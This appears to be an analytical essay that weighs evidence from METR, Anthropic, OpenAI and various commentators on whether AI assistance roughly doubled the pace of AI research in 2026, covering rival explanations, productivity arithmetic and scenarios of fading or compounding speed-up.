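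Anthropic staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, but that there were signs fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The finding therefore contradicted what several informed people expected, though nobody had specified the expected curve and its margin of error in advance.

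### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The redactions most affect the 80 percent figure, because the public can see the benchmark scores but very little of the reasoning about causes. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

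Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome news of faster research. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it had understated the acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. We would expect this drop if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals.

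The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which METR lists as a reason it might be overstating the change. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, but progress in Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's slope then roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in public models alone. Nostalgebraist's explanation for the slow period is that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. This would explain the data as a single speedup that reached the two companies at different times, rather than two speedups across the industry.

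This is the most serious rival explanation because it also weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well over a year without much help from AI agents, so a breakthrough in training can apparently have lasting effects. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, several months before its slope changed. METR had internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check how it ruled out the alternative.

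In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that the points on the graph also fit a jump in ability with Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at about 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from building a larger model happens only once. METR argued against a jump alone as the explanation, and dprkay's reading still includes some acceleration, though the growth rate less than doubles.

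METR's figure might also be too low. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. But the main worry is that the index could overstate progress, because it measures tasks that a computer or language model can grade. Progress on such tasks could double while progress in choosing research problems stayed the same.

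### How much AI must help researchers

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain in the work that researchers do. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. AI improves through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. To double the total, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
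2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. A two- to threefold speed-up then takes four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labor has to keep growing. Cotra's tentative estimate for today is about tenfold.

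In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the agreement striking. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's work does not necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

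Cotra's figure is also very sensitive to its starting point. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold, AI causes 80 percent of it, and half of past progress came from algorithms, then algorithms have to improve only about 1.6 times as fast, which takes less than three times as much labor.

Most other estimates are closer to this lower figure. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. METR suspected that even these answers were too high.

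In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent. If the other 60 percent with agents would do as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This measure is crude because a team can't easily reorganize for three months.

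Anthropic's figures on code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models imply that researchers are more than twice as productive. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in research output, eight times as much code doubles the output. Others at METR dispute his assumptions, and the assumption about code quality is the obvious weak point.

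### Naam's calculation and real research tasks

Naam estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. This does not directly contradict METR's result, because a loop can double the speed of progress and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating without more staff and compute.

METR's unreleased models affect Naam's evidence from capability scores, because outsiders could score only released models. On the ECI, the released models stayed close to the trend since 2024. Naam also used OpenAI's records of how often agents complete real research tasks, and he saw no acceleration in them. Anthropic's unreleased models don't affect that evidence, since it comes from another company.

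Even with the new data, the loop appears too weak to sustain itself. On the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it would sustain itself only if each point on the index made AI research about 15 percent more productive. The AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If staff became 12 times as productive over those 29 points, the gain would be only about 9 percent per point, and the poll behind the 12-fold figure is probably too optimistic. The comparison assumes that a point means the same on both indexes and that r, the returns to software research, is 1. A higher r would lower the 15 percent threshold.

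In November, Naam extended his criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to grade them, whereas real research is messier. He finds that agents in OpenAI's and Google's internal data complete far shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures.

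OpenAI's latest figures support him on the level of ability but are less clear on its growth. OpenAI estimates the share of research tasks that its agents complete on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still fail at more than half of the shorter tasks, so their 50 percent horizon on this work is below about three hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tests. A rough curve through these figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Naam instead measured the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time and found much slower growth from June to October. Both results can be right, because agents may improve on long tasks without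 becoming reliable on short ones.

The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

The use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI agent work a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. This spending measures an input to research, and it could grow quickly even if each extra dollar added very little. Because research effort has been rising rapidly, OpenAI's steady gain of 16.4 points a year is also weaker evidence of strong feedback.

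### Discoveries and the comparison with mathematics

In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests. An index based on such tests could therefore rise faster than the amount of useful work AI does.

In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Each kind of record has its own weaknesses. Discoveries of software flaws can jump when cheap AI agents search old code, then fall once the agents have found the easy ones. In mathematics, researchers may choose problems because AI is likely to solve them. New algorithms are the most relevant to a feedback loop, but only some of them make AI research faster, and companies keep many of the most valuable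 ones secret. Discoveries in any of these fields could also rise because more people and computers are searching, even if each search is no more productive.

The most dramatic results since then have come from mathematics. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

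This strengthens Patel's argument that AI research may follow the same path as mathematics. At least in a field where a computer can check the work, performance can go from weak to exceptional in a few years. But a famous proof is weak evidence that the growth rate has changed, because the ability to find proofs may improve smoothly for years without attracting notice until it is enough to solve a particular problem.

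Every AI-designed test in METR's November update failed, which suggests that skill at proofs and programming doesn't automatically bring good judgment. OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian article on OpenAI's figures. But one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ideas for initial training. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure that this would last.

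### A one-time doubling or a rising speed

METR's result could mean that AI has sped up progress once, or that each gain in ability is still speeding it up further. The two are hard to tell apart with one year of data.

A one-time gain in speed from AI would fade because researchers would use up ideas faster. Suppose that r is 1, that staff and other outside inputs triple research effort every year, and that doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much effort. If AI doubled the speed in October 2025 and its contribution then stayed the same, progress would slow to 1.4 times its old speed after a year and 1.2 times after two.

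At the doubled speed, software efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so research effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. Outside inputs supply a threefold increase, so AI would have to supply another threefold increase every year to maintain that speed. If METR is right that AI is the cause, a lasting doubling would itself be evidence of continuing feedback. For the speed to keep rising, AI's contribution would have to grow even faster.

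The table compares the two cases with a third, in which the speed rises by the same amount every month. It treats the index as a measure of software progress alone and gives all speeds as multiples of the rate before October 2025.

| What happens from October 2025 | Speed at the start | Speed after one year | Average in the first year | Average in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-time gain fades | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
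| The higher speed lasts | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The speed keeps rising | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

All three first-year averages fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The timing of individual models could in principle help distinguish a steady speed from a rising one, which would produce less progress in the first half of the year. But the two paths would differ by only about 3 points on Anthropic's index halfway through the year. Mythos arrived at about that time, and a jump from its larger size could easily hide the difference.

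The data support a faster average pace at Anthropic over the past year, but they do not establish that its pace is still rising with capability. The public ECI suggests a steady pace for the industry, while METR's mention of recent increases in some growth rates suggests that Anthropic's pace may still be rising. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this would require the gains to compound, which the published evidence can't yet test.

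Another year of scores should show which of the three paths AI progress is following, if outsiders can again see the unreleased models. The result may be harder to interpret if companies deliberately slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged them to do in September 2026, because slower progress could then be due to that decision rather than to weaker returns to research.
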